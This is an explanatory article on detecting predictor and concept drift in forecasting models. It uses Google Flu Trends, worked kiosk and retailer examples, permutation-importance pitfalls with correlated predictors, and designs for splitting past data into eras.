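# How to detect that a model's reliance on a predictor no longer holds

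## What it means for a predictor to stop holding

A predictive model uses things people can observe, called predictors, to estimate something unknown, called the outcome. For example, a bank estimates the risk of default from income and past debts. Every such model relies on a relationship found in past data continuing to hold. Sometimes that relationship weakens, disappears or reverses, but the model keeps producing forecasts as before. Economists and machine-learning researchers have studied this problem mostly separately, and their names for it are numerous and confusing.

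### Google Flu Trends

The textbook case is Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already collected that share from clinics, but its figures came out one to two weeks later, so the search data was attractive because it was faster. *Psychological AI*, an article on algorithm design, recounts that Google's engineers went through 50 million queries, kept 45, fitted a model to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008.

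When swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009, well outside the usual season, Google Flu Trends' estimates ran too low for months. Google rebuilt the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic, and Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) evaluated the new version for Google and the CDC in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. Later the estimates ran too high, in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 and at times by more than 50%. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the service was predicting more than double the CDC's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). The service also placed that winter's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

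The usual explanation at the time was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for information about flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted that this could account for two years of errors, because the model had withstood earlier flu scares. They proposed two other causes. First, the developers had 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match, so some queries were bound to follow the flu by coincidence. They had already removed searches about high school basketball for this reason, but the model still partly detected winter, which does not help in a spring pandemic. Second, Google had changed its search service. It reported in June 2011 that its search page now suggested additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it returned possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase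 in illness. The evidence for this second cause is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 queries, but searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors.

The test on 2007 to 2008 was out-of-sample, meaning that it used data not used to build the model. This was the right kind of test, but it was not enough because that winter resembled the training years. Both belonged to the same era, a block of consecutive data that an analyst treats as one setting, assuming that relationships stay roughly constant within it. An out-of-sample test within one era gives no information about whether those relationships will hold in the next.

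### Input shift and relationship shift

Write X for the predictors and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two, splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is once the input is known. Either factor can change without the other.

A kiosk sells 40 umbrellas on a rainy day and 5 on a dry one, and its owner forecasts sales from the weather. If a wet year brings more rainy days but the kiosk still sells 40 umbrellas on each, P(X) has changed but P(Y | X) has not. This is input shift, and the owner's daily forecasts remain correct. If instead a rival opens across the street and sales on rainy days drop to 15, P(Y | X) has changed, even though it rains as often as before. This is relationship shift, and the forecasts are wrong on every rainy day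 until the owner revises them. If Google's changes to its search page had the effect that Lazer and colleagues suspected, they also caused relationship shift, because the same volume of searches then corresponded to less flu.

Input shift can be harmful. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that a model can fail on inputs its training data hardly covered. A kiosk owner who has never seen snow has no basis for a forecast when it snows, even if people's habits in the snow haven't changed in a century.

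The names vary by field and sometimes by author. Machine-learning researchers often call input shift "covariate shift" or "virtual drift", and relationship shift "concept shift" or "real concept drift". Plain "concept drift" can mean either, or any change in the joint distribution. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) adds the terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" drift. Economists speak of "instabilities", and of a "structural break" when a regression's parameters undergo a lasting change at some date. Definitions of the same term can also differ. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines real drift as a change in P(Y | X), the outcome given the input, while *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines it as a change in P(X | Y), the input given the outcome. It therefore helps to check which distribution a writer means when claiming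 that a method detects "drift".

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does the predictor still work?" can mean at least three things: whether the model still uses it, whether it still carries information about the outcome, and whether using it the way this model does still lowers the error. The answers can differ, as the kiosk example shows.

Suppose it used to rain one day in five, so average sales were 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 umbrellas a day. The owner's model is frozen, so it keeps forecasting 40 for rain and 5 for dry weather. We can compare it with two forecasts that ignore the weather. The first, the benchmark, always gives the past average of 12, and the second uses the new average of each period. The figures are mean squared errors and leave out random day-to-day variation.

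| Period | Frozen model (40 or 5) | Past average (12) | New average, without weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: rain on 20% of days, sales 40 or 5 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| Wet year: rain on 50% of days, sales 40 or 5 | 0 | 416.5 | 306.25 |
| Rival opens: rain on 20% of days, sales 15 or 5 | 125 | 41 | 16 |
| Rival gives umbrellas away in the rain: rain on 20% of days, sales 5 or 5 | 245 | 49 | 0 |

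The model uses rain in every row. Its forecast changes by 35 umbrellas when the weather changes, because the owner built it that way. This is the model's reliance on the predictor. One common way to gauge it is permutation importance, the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one predictor's values among the cases.

The last column shows whether rain still carries information. A model refitted to the new data would have zero error in every row if it included the weather, so the last column is the loss from leaving the weather out. That loss is small but real, at 16, after the rival opens, and falls to zero once the rival gives umbrellas away.

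Comparing the frozen model with the past average answers the remaining question. When the rival opens, rain still carries information and the model still uses it, but the owner would do better to ignore the weather. The past average has an error of 41, against 125 for the model, because the model greatly overestimates the effect of rain.

Suppose the outcome is βx plus noise with variance σ², where the predictor x has mean zero and variance v. A forecaster who ignores x has an expected squared error of σ² + β²v, and knowing β exactly reduces this by β²v, to σ². A frozen model with an old, positive coefficient b has an error of σ² + (b − β)²v, which is larger than the error of ignoring x when β falls below half of b. A predictor can therefore keep its sign and nearly half its old strength, and still make the forecasts of a model that hasn't been updated worse than if the model ignored it.

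The same expression shows that the relationship and the accuracy can each change without the other. If β doubles while the variance of x falls to a quarter, β²v stays the same. If β is constant and x varies more, β²v rises, as it did in the kiosk's wet year. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of economic forecasting, works through several such examples and concludes that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. She advises anyone who cares about forecasts to evaluate the forecasts rather than rely on tests for parameter breaks.

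Google Flu Trends is a mixed case, like the kiosk with a rival across the street. Its model used only searches. Over the out-of-sample period that Lazer and colleagues examined, its mean absolute error was 0.486, against 0.311 for a simple model built on older CDC figures and the time of year. Using searches as Google did was therefore less accurate than leaving them out. But a model that combined searches with the older CDC figures had an error of 0.232, lower than either alone, so the searches had kept a good part of their information.

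Most earlier studies of Google Flu Trends compared its estimates with the finished CDC figures, but clinics report late, so officials had only incomplete figures in any given week. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times as large as that of the incomplete figures, even leaving out the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were especially poor. They then corrected Google's estimates each week with a regression on the previous three weeks of data. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the incomplete CDC figures. Searches were therefore still a good predictor of flu, even though Google's model was bad.

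### Sudden, gradual, recurring and temporary change

The relationship between a predictor and an outcome can change suddenly. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on shopping, new market regulations and equipment failure as examples. Sudden changes are the easiest to date afterwards, and they make predictions worse immediately.

Gradual change is harder to see, and the term covers two patterns. In one, an old and a new relationship coexist for a while, and the new one appears more and more often. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) uses the example of a newspaper reader who starts thinking of buying a flat and gradually reads more property news. Her first few property articles look like noise, and a recommendation model could reasonably ignore them. In the other pattern, often called incremental, a single relationship changes in small steps.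 *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the example of credit card fraud, whose patterns change over time. Each week looks like the one before, so the change is visible only in a comparison over a long period.

In recurring drift, an old relationship returns. The seasons are the standard example, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* counts them as such. *Learning from Data Streams*, however, reserves "drift" for changes that nobody could foresee, and regards a hotter summer and a colder winter as part of what the model ought to have learned. Specifying the model's inputs resolves much of this disagreement. If the month is among the predictors, a relationship that differs between January and July is part of P(Y | X); otherwise, the same data will show the relationship shifting twice a year.

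A temporary change ends and may never recur. Rossi cites work which found that oil prices were an important predictor of stock prices in the 1970s but later lost that importance. Financial forecasting seems to have many such episodes, in which a method works for a short time and a different method works in the next episode. Temporary and lasting changes look alike while they are under way, so a forecaster has to either bet that the change will last and refit on the new data, or bet that it will pass and wait.

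### Where the change comes from

A predictor usually stops holding for one of four reasons. The way it is measured may change while its name stays the same, as when Google altered its search page. The population may change, so that a model built on one group of patients or customers is applied to another. A government or company may change its policy, and people act differently under the new rules. Finally, people may adapt to the forecast itself. Rossi cites a study in which some stock-trading rules stopped performing shortly after they were published, presumably because other traders had begun to use them.

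The dataset often doesn't include whatever causes a predictor to stop holding. Bayram and colleagues describe a model that predicts temperature using only past records of place and time. Climate change slowly makes the model inaccurate, but no column in the data records it.

The Lucas critique explains why a change in policy can stop a predictor from holding. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) observed that the relationships in economic data largely result from people's decisions, which depend on the rules they expect to live under. When the rules change, the decisions change, and so do the relationships. A model estimated under the old policy is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a new one, however well it has forecast so far.

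Lucas's example was the Phillips curve, the observation that high inflation tends to go with low unemployment, which some economists took to mean that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, each seller sees the price of his own goods rise and cannot tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are going up. The seller attributes a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the rise to real demand and produces more, where τ² is the variance of relative prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. With both equal to 1, the seller treats half of any surprise as real. If policy becomes more erratic and σ² rises to 3, the share falls to a quarter, and inflation surprises have half their former effect on output. Steady, fully expected inflation has no effect. The curve would therefore look dependable in the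 old data but fail when a government tried to exploit it.

Lucas thought his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, since people mostly adapt slowly and forecasters can keep adjusting their equations. He warned of exceptions, such as an income tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary, which immediately changes how much of their after-tax income people spend.

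Policy can also hide a relationship that still exists. If a central bank watches a predictor of inflation and offsets every change it points to, inflation stays flat and the predictor looks useless in the data. Rossi notes that forecasting models may fail for this reason on the quantities policymakers try to control. The bank would be mistaken to drop the predictor, because it needs those forecasts to keep inflation flat.

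### The order of work

To check a predictor, an analyst first measures how much the model relies on it and how much lower the error is with it than without it. The analyst then divides the past into eras, because an average over twenty years can hide the fact that a predictor helped for ten and hurt for ten. The differences between eras need to be tested, since even a useful predictor will have bad years by chance. Next, the analyst looks for the cause, because the remedy depends on it. A changed measurement calls for repairing the data, a changed relationship for refitting the model, and a coincidence for dropping the predictor. After making the fix, the analyst monitors the model in use, which is hardest when there is a long outcome delay, the time between a prediction and when the true outcome is known.

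## Measuring a model's reliance and a predictor's worth

A model can go on using a predictor that no longer helps it, so analysts need to measure the model's reliance on a predictor separately from the predictor's worth. They commonly use five measures, which give mostly similar results while a model is new but differ when the relationship between the predictor and the outcome changes.

Suppose an outcome y depends on one predictor x, with y = βx + noise. The predictor has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance σ² and is independent of x. A frozen model predicts y as bx. Its coefficient b was correct when it was estimated, but β may have changed since.

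### Five measures

The refitted coefficient is the estimate of β that an analyst gets by running the regression again on recent data. The analyst can use it to check whether the relationship has changed, without using the frozen model. But if the true relationship is a curve, the slope of a fitted line depends on where the inputs lie, so an input shift can look like a relationship shift. For example, if y = x², a line fitted to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and a line fitted to inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2 has a slope of 3.

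Attribution size measures how much the predictor moves the model's output. An attribution assigns part of a single prediction to a single input, and in this model it is bx. The mean of its square over all cases is b². (Software often reports the mean absolute value instead, but squares have the same units as the other measures.) Attributions can be computed without outcomes, which makes them attractive for monitoring a model in use, but they don't show whether the predictions are right.

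Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling a predictor x, uses the outcomes. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001. It measures how much worse the frozen model would be if x varied as usual but carried no information. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this quantity "model reliance" and define it as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and 1 means no reliance. The value can be below 1 if the model treats x and y as rising together when in fact one falls as the other rises, because shuffling then reduces the error.

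The ratio is awkward for comparing eras because it depends on the noise. With b = β = 1 and σ² = 1, the error rises from 1 to 3, so the ratio is 3. If the noise variance triples and nothing else changes, the error rises from 3 to 5 and the ratio drops to 1.67. The ratio drops to nearly the same value, 1.59, if β falls to 0.4 and the noise is unchanged. Fisher and colleagues also allow a definition by difference, error after minus error before, which is 2 at both noise levels. The figures below use the difference.

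A fourth measure, the gain over the average, compares the frozen model's error using the actual values of x with its error when x is replaced by its average in every case. It shows whether the model, without refitting, does better with the predictor than without it.

The last measure is the difference in error between two new models fitted to recent data, one with x and one without. This is the predictor's worth to someone willing to refit. Fisher and colleagues call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models have only the fitting procedure in common, and they point out that it does not measure how much either model relies on x.

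### When the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.4

As the previous section showed, the frozen model's expected squared error is σ² + (β − b)² when x has variance 1. After shuffling, the x in the forecast has nothing to do with the x behind the outcome. The two then contribute separately, and the error is σ² + β² + b². Subtracting one from the other gives the permutation importance:

(β² + b²) − (β − b)² = 2bβ

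If the analyst instead replaces x with its average, which is 0, the model always predicts 0 and its error is σ² + β². The gain over the average is therefore

β² − (β − b)² = b(2β − b)

If b is positive, this is negative when β is below b/2, the threshold already found. With enough data to estimate the coefficient precisely, a refitted model has an error of σ² with x and σ² + β² without it, so the gain from x after refitting is β². In the table, b = 1.

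| Measure | Formula | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted coefficient | β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attribution size | b² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 2bβ | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gain over the average | b(2β − b) | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Gain after refitting | β² | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |

When β falls to 0.4, the frozen model forecasts worse than it would without x. Attribution size doesn't change, and permutation importance falls from 2 to 0.8, which wrongly suggests that x still improves the forecasts, only less than before. The predictor still has some worth, since refitting would turn the loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.16. The difference of 0.36 is (β − b)², the loss caused by the outdated coefficient.

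If x has variance v rather than 1, the values in every row except the first are multiplied by v. A rise in permutation importance may therefore mean only that the predictor has started to vary more.

### Why shuffling flatters a predictor

Permutation importance exceeds the gain over the average by b², the attribution size, because shuffling adds error as well as removing information. The model receives wrong values of x, and its forecasts vary with them, which makes them less accurate. A positive permutation importance therefore proves only that the right values of x are better than random ones, not that using x is better than leaving it out.

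The umbrella kiosk is another example. After the rival opens, the owner's model has a mean squared error of 125, and shuffling the weather among the days raises it to 237. Rain's permutation importance is therefore 112, which makes it look useful, but always forecasting 12 gives an error of only 41.

Permutation importance overstates a predictor's worth even when the model is new. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) restates a theorem for linear models fitted by least squares: on the data used for fitting, a predictor's expected permutation importance per case is 2b² times its variance, where b is its coefficient. This is twice the gain from using the predictor's actual values instead of its average. The doubling is harmless in a new model because it applies to every predictor and so doesn't change their ranking. In an old model, the true gain can become negative while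 the permutation importance is still well above zero.

For one predictor in a linear model, an analyst can correct for this by subtracting the attribution size from the permutation importance and checking the sign. For other models, the predictor's average may not be a meaningful input. If the predictor records whether a day was rainy, for example, an average of 0.2 describes no actual day. The analyst can instead shuffle the predictor many times, average the resulting forecasts for each case, and compute the error of those averages. The gain from the predictor is this error minus the error of the original forecasts, and if it is negative, the model is better off without the predictor. Under squared error, permutation importance exceeds this gain by the variance of the forecasts across the shuffles, for any kind of model.

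The gain after refitting can also mislead, though less seriously, because estimating a coefficient from n cases adds about σ²/n to the expected error on new data. With σ² = 1 and 60 cases, that is about 0.017. A predictor with β = 0.1 lowers the error by only 0.01, so a refitted model would do slightly better without it, even though the predictor is really related to the outcome.

### How a second predictor hides the loss of the first

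Most models have many predictors, and some of them are correlated. Suppose a retailer predicts customers' spending from their income, x₁, and their rent, x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. At first both matter equally (β₁ = β₂ = 1), and the frozen model has both coefficients right. Then income stops mattering and rent matters twice as much (β₁ = 0, β₂ = 2).

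| Measure for income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted coefficient, income alone | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Refitted coefficient, with rent in the regression | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution size | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 1.8 |
| Gain over the average | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gain after refitting | 0.19 | 0 |

Income has lost all of its own connection with spending, but permutation importance drops by only a tenth. The formula that Fisher and colleagues give for linear models explains why. In this notation, the permutation importance of x₁ is

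2b₁[β₁ + ρ(β₂ − b₂)]

The second term is zero as long as the model has the right coefficient for rent. When that coefficient is too small, income makes up for most of the shortfall, because people with high incomes also tend to pay high rents. The figures of 1.8 and 0.8 correctly show that the frozen model would do worse without income, but they are not evidence that income itself still matters.

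The overall error would hardly reveal the problem either. The changes in the two coefficients largely cancel, so the model's squared error rises by only 0.2, while the outcome's variance, excluding noise, is about 4.

The same formula can also implicate the wrong predictor. Suppose that rent stops mattering and income's effect stays the same, so that β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. The permutation importance of income falls from 2 to 0.2, and its gain over the average falls from 1 to −0.8. The frozen model would now forecast better without income, even though only income still has an effect of its own. This happens because the model counts the same information twice, and removing either predictor would eliminate most of the resulting error.

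Regressing spending on both predictors at once separates these cases but makes the coefficient estimates less precise. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient, the typical size of its sampling error, is 2.3 times what it would be if the predictors were unrelated, so an analyst needs over five times as much data to detect a change of the same size. The gain after refitting was only 0.19 for income even in the original era, because a model without income gives rent a larger coefficient and recovers most of the lost accuracy. That gain has little room to fall, so an analyst who watches only the accuracy of a regularly refitted model might barely notice if income lost all its predictive value.

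Fisher and colleagues propose a measure, conditional model reliance, that isolates the information only one predictor can supply. They shuffle income only among customers who pay the same rent. If exact matches are rare, they predict income from rent, shuffle the residuals, and add them back to the predictions. In the linear case, the resulting rise in error is 2b₁β₁(1 − ρ²). Unlike ordinary shuffling, which got both of the retailer's cases wrong, this measure correctly falls from 0.38 to zero when income stops mattering and stays at 0.38 when only rent stops mattering.

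### Impossible customers

The arithmetic so far has been for linear models, which apply the same coefficients to every case. Flexible models don't, and ordinary shuffling tests them on combinations of values for which they have no data, such as customers with tiny incomes and enormous rents. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. When pregnancy is shuffled, the importance score depends on predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

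To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known linear formula with ten predictors, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. They fitted linear models, neural networks and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) to 2,000 cases at a time. The linear models ranked the predictors correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated predictors above three others with the same true coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. With no correlation, all of the methods gave the correct order. More data removed the distortion for weak correlations but not for strong ones.

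In another simulation, the second predictor had no effect on the outcome. The random forest had learned this well enough where there were data. Outside that region, its trees based their predictions on the nearest data, so the forecast changed with the irrelevant predictor, and shuffling made that predictor look important.

A flexible model's permutation importance can therefore change between eras when the correlation between two predictors changes, even if the expected outcome for every real customer stays the same. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that SHAP, a widely used attribution method, has the same weakness because it also evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

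Conditional shuffling is better but can still produce unrealistic cases. Borgonovo and colleagues took two predictors that ranged from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.95, and shuffled only the unpredictable part of one. Most of the new points stayed near the real data, but some fell outside the range. To prevent this, they convert each predictor to the scale of a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the unpredictable part on that scale, and convert back, which keeps every value within the range of the data. They prove that the shuffled cases then follow the same distribution as the real ones, provided that the converted predictors are jointly normal. Real data may violate this assumption, for instance when predictors depend on each other only in extreme conditions.

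### Shared credit

Correlation can also make a predictor look less important than it is. *Please Stop Permuting Features* raises the correlation while holding the true coefficients fixed. If each predictor's covariance with the outcome is held fixed instead, a regression divides the weight among the correlated predictors, and *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) discusses how permutation importance then depends on the size of the group. If each predictor has variance 1 and a covariance of 1 with the outcome, a single predictor has a coefficient of 1 and a permutation importance of 2. Two predictors with a correlation of 0.9 each have a coefficient of 0.53 and an importance of 0.55. With ten predictors at the same pairwise correlation, each has an importance of about 0.02, and an analyst who dropped every predictor below 0.1 would lose all the group's information.

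This can look like decay when a team adds columns to its dataset and refits, because the old predictors immediately lose importance even though the world hasn't changed. Shuffling the whole group together, so that each customer receives another customer's income and rent as a pair, shows whether the group is still as useful. In the retailer's first change, the pair's permutation importance was 7.6 both before and after, so income and rent together were as useful as before, and only the division of importance between them had shifted.

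The split isn't even unique. Before anything changed, the retailer could have used income alone or rent alone, with a coefficient of 1.9 in either case, and the squared error would have been only 0.19 above the best model's. Yet income's permutation importance is 7.2 in the income-only model, zero in the rent-only model, and 2 in the model that uses both. A team that refits every month with a procedure that picks a few predictors could see income's importance jump between these values because of sampling noise.

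Fisher and colleagues therefore compute a range called model class reliance. They choose a family of models, keep all of those whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. If the highest is low, the predictor can be dropped with little loss of accuracy, and if the lowest is high, every good model in the family needs it. The method can also be applied to a model whose workings are secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS's scores. That conclusion depends on their family containing at least one accurate model that relies on those factors as much as COMPAS does. Computing the range for neural networks was still an open problem when they wrote.

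### Coefficients or forecasts

The retailer's coefficients changed completely while its forecasts became only slightly worse. Rossi's examples show why parameter breaks are neither sufficient nor necessary for a change in forecasting performance.

A break in β isn't sufficient to change a forecaster's expected error. Suppose a forecaster assumes that y is unpredictable and always forecasts zero. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus β² times the variance of x. If x has variance 0.5, β is 0 and the noise variance is 2, the error is 2. If β then rises to 1 while the noise variance falls to 1.5, the error is still 2, so the forecaster's record doesn't show that y has gone from unpredictable to partly predictable.

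A predictor's usefulness can also change while its coefficient stays constant. Rossi compares a forecaster who knows β with one who ignores x and forecasts the average outcome of the last R periods. Suppose β is always 0.5, the noise variance is 1 and R = 100. While x has a variance of 1, the forecaster who knows β has an expected squared error that is lower by 0.26. If the variance of x jumps to 4, this advantage rises to 1.01 in the next period, almost four times as much, but a test for a break in β would have no break to detect.

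Rossi's advice to evaluate the forecasts themselves is right for someone deciding whether to keep using a model. It favours measuring the gain over the average for a frozen model, and the gain after refitting for one that the team can update. But some people care about the coefficient, such as an economist who may want to know whether a new policy has changed how households respond to interest rates, regardless of whether forecasts got worse.

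Rossi reports a counterargument by the econometrician Francis Diebold that forecast tests are appropriate for judging forecasts but can lose power when used to examine a specific feature of a model, such as the stability of a parameter. An in-sample test, run on the same data used to estimate the parameter, may then be better.

The loss of power can be large. Suppose β falls from 1 to 0.4, with σ² = 1 and normally distributed x and noise, and the analyst has 50 cases from before the change and 50 from after. The difference between the two estimated coefficients has a standard error of about 0.2, so the drop of 0.6 is three standard errors. The frozen model's mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.36, but squared errors vary so much that this rise is only about one standard error. An analyst who looked only at the model's error would probably attribute the rise to chance. Comparing the frozen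 model with a forecast of zero on the same cases detects the change more clearly, at about 2.7 standard errors, because much of the noise affects both forecasts and cancels.

The usual objection to in-sample evidence is overfitting. A researcher who tries enough predictors will find some that fit the past by chance, as the developers of Google Flu Trends probably did. Rossi gives this as a reason to prefer out-of-sample evaluation, but concedes that researchers can also search for a model that happens to do well in the held-out period. The objection is much weaker for an analyst who specified one coefficient in advance and wants to know whether it changed.

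## Dividing past data into eras

An analyst can compute any of the five measures separately for each era and compare the results. The comparison depends on where the eras begin and end, and on which eras the analyst uses to fit the model and which to test it.

### Where to put the boundaries

The best boundaries are the dates of events that the analyst knew about before looking at the model's errors, such as a new law or a pandemic. A common choice for US economic data is the mid-1980s, when several broad economic measures became much less volatile, as Rossi notes.

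A new era should start when the way a variable is measured changes, even if nothing else happened. Rossi's series for US inflation uses one price index until 1991 and a slightly different one afterwards, to match the Federal Reserve's forecasts. Stock and Watson (2003) mention in *Forecasting Output and Inflation* that economists have to keep redefining the money supply as new financial instruments appear. If a coefficient changes at such a date, the new definition may be the only reason.

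If no known event suggests a boundary, eras of equal length are a reasonable default. They are arbitrary, but the analyst can't adjust them to get a particular result. An analyst who tries every boundary and reports the one with the biggest contrast between eras will often find a big one even in stable data, so tests for structural breaks at an unknown date have to correct for this search.

Eras also need a minimum length. In the previous section's example, 50 cases on each side of the change were enough for a drop of 0.6 in the coefficient to equal three standard errors. With n cases in each era, that standard error is about √(2/n), so detecting a drop of 0.3 at the same threshold takes 200 cases per era. Eras should also contain whole seasonal cycles, since comparing January to June with July to December would mix seasonal effects with decay. If an era is very long, a predictor can fail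 and recover within it without much effect on the average.

If outcomes take time to unfold, the analyst must leave a gap between eras. Suppose the outcome is economic growth over the next four quarters, and a new era begins in January 1985. The outcome for a case from the last quarter of 1984 then falls entirely in 1985, so training on that case would give the model information from the era on which it will be tested. Leaving all four quarters of 1984 out of the training data prevents this. An analyst who also trains on data from after the test era needs a second gap between that era and the later data.

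Overlapping outcomes also make an era seem to contain more independent data than it does. When each outcome is growth over four quarters, ten years of quarterly data contain 40 cases but only ten separate years of growth, and neighbouring cases share three of their four quarters. The formula √(2/n) would greatly understate the uncertainty here, so Stock and Watson recommend standard errors that allow for correlation between the errors.

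### Using only what was known at the time

To test how well a predictor would have worked in the past, the analyst has to use only what a forecaster could have known at the time. Stock and Watson describe how to do this with quarterly data. To forecast the first quarter of 1990, a researcher estimates the model on data up to the last quarter of 1989, records the forecast, moves forward one quarter and repeats. They call this "pseudo" out-of-sample forecasting because the researcher already has the later data but keeps them out of the model. The analyst must choose predictors under the same rule. If an analyst picks the best of 50 predictors using the full data and then "forecasts" with it from 1970 onwards, the choice depends on data that a forecaster in 1970 would not have had.

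A predictor can also include information from later years because of how it is calculated. Economists often use the output gap, which is the distance of output from its trend. A common method estimates each year's trend partly from later years' data. Stock and Watson used a version that excludes later data. Rescaling a predictor by its average over the whole dataset is a milder case of the same mistake.

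Agencies revise many official statistics after publication, so a test on today's data can use figures that a forecaster in 1975 didn't have. Suppose β = 1 and the first published value of x differs from the final one by an independent random error with variance 0.5. In a test on final values, the predictor lowers the mean squared error by 1 compared with ignoring it. A forecaster who applied the same coefficient to the first published values would have lowered it by only 0.5. The benchmark forecast should also use only the data available at the time. This mattered for Google Flu Trends, because health officials had only incomplete CDC figures when it published its estimates.

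Archives now keep the successive versions of many economic series, but which version of the outcome to use is less obvious. Rossi compares inflation forecasts with the second revision of the official figure. Stock and Watson use final figures for economic output because they reason that the best estimate of the outcome gives the best test of a true relationship. They consider revisions a smaller problem for their study because neither asset prices nor consumer price indices are revised. A check of whether a model was useful should use the input values available on the day of the forecast and whichever version of the outcome the forecast's users care about.

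### Four designs

Suppose the past data has six eras of equal size. The true coefficient β is 1 in the first four and 0.4 in the last two, and x has variance 1 throughout. Assume that each era has enough data to estimate its coefficient exactly, so a model's coefficient is the average of the coefficients in the eras it was trained on.

Splitting the data into halves is the simplest design. The first three eras give a coefficient of 1 and the last three give 0.6, so the analyst sees a decline but underestimates it, because the split falls one era before the change. Halves are good for a quick look at many predictors, and they leave a lot of data for each estimate. But a predictor that failed for a few years in the middle and then recovered could look the same in both halves.

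In the other three designs, the analyst trains a model on some eras and tests it on another. Leave-one-era-out uses every era except the test era for training. An expanding window uses all eras before the test era, and a rolling window uses only a fixed length of recent data, here one era. The table gives the gain over the average, which is b(2β − b) for a model with coefficient b.

| Era tested | True β | Leave-one-era-out | Expanding window | Rolling window |
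|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | – | – |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.07 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

Leave-one-era-out tests every era, including the first, and each test uses nearly all the data, so it is a good way to find eras that differ from the rest. The expanding window imitates a forecaster who refits regularly and keeps all past data. In era 6, this forecaster's predictions are still less accurate with the predictor than without it, because four of the five training eras are out of date. A forecaster with a rolling window has recovered by then, but has a noisier estimate. With 50 cases per era, estimating the coefficient adds about 0.02 to the squared error for the rolling window but only 0.004 for an expanding window of five eras, so the expanding window is slightly better as long as nothing changes.

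Leave-one-era-out does not imitate forecasting, because it can train on eras later than the one it tests. When it tests era 5, the training data include era 6, in which the new relationship already held, so the loss is 0.07 instead of the 0.2 a real forecaster would have had.

Training on later eras to predict earlier ones is still a valid test of stability. A model trained on era 1 and tested on era 6 has a squared error 0.36 higher than a model refitted to era 6. Training on era 6 and testing on era 1 gives the same excess, because (b − β)² doesn't depend on the order. But the order does affect how a model compares with simply predicting the average. The era 1 model's squared error in era 6 is 0.2 higher than that of the average, while the era 6 model's squared error in era 1 is 0.64 lower. An analyst who tested only backwards would see that the relationship had changed but would wrongly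 conclude that the old model was still worth using.

### More rows do not replace more eras

A bank may have data on millions of loans but only two recessions. It can estimate precisely how income related to default in each recession, but it has only two examples from which to judge how that relationship might differ in the next one.

Suppose β varies between eras with a standard deviation of 0.3 around a long-run average, and the analyst has five eras of 50 rows each. With noise of variance 1, the standard error of the estimated long-run average is √(0.3²/5 + 1/250), or 0.15. Increasing each era to 5,000 rows reduces it only to 0.13, whereas having 20 eras of 50 rows reduces it to 0.07. Even if the analyst knew the average exactly, β in the next era would still typically differ from it by 0.3.

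The spread of β between eras is even harder to estimate than its average. If β is normally distributed across eras and measured without error, an observed standard deviation of 0.3 over five eras gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.86 for the true value. With 20 eras, the interval is 0.23 to 0.44. Five eras can also be too few to reveal failures. A predictor with a 20% chance of failing in each era, independently of the others, has about a one in three chance of not failing in any of the five.

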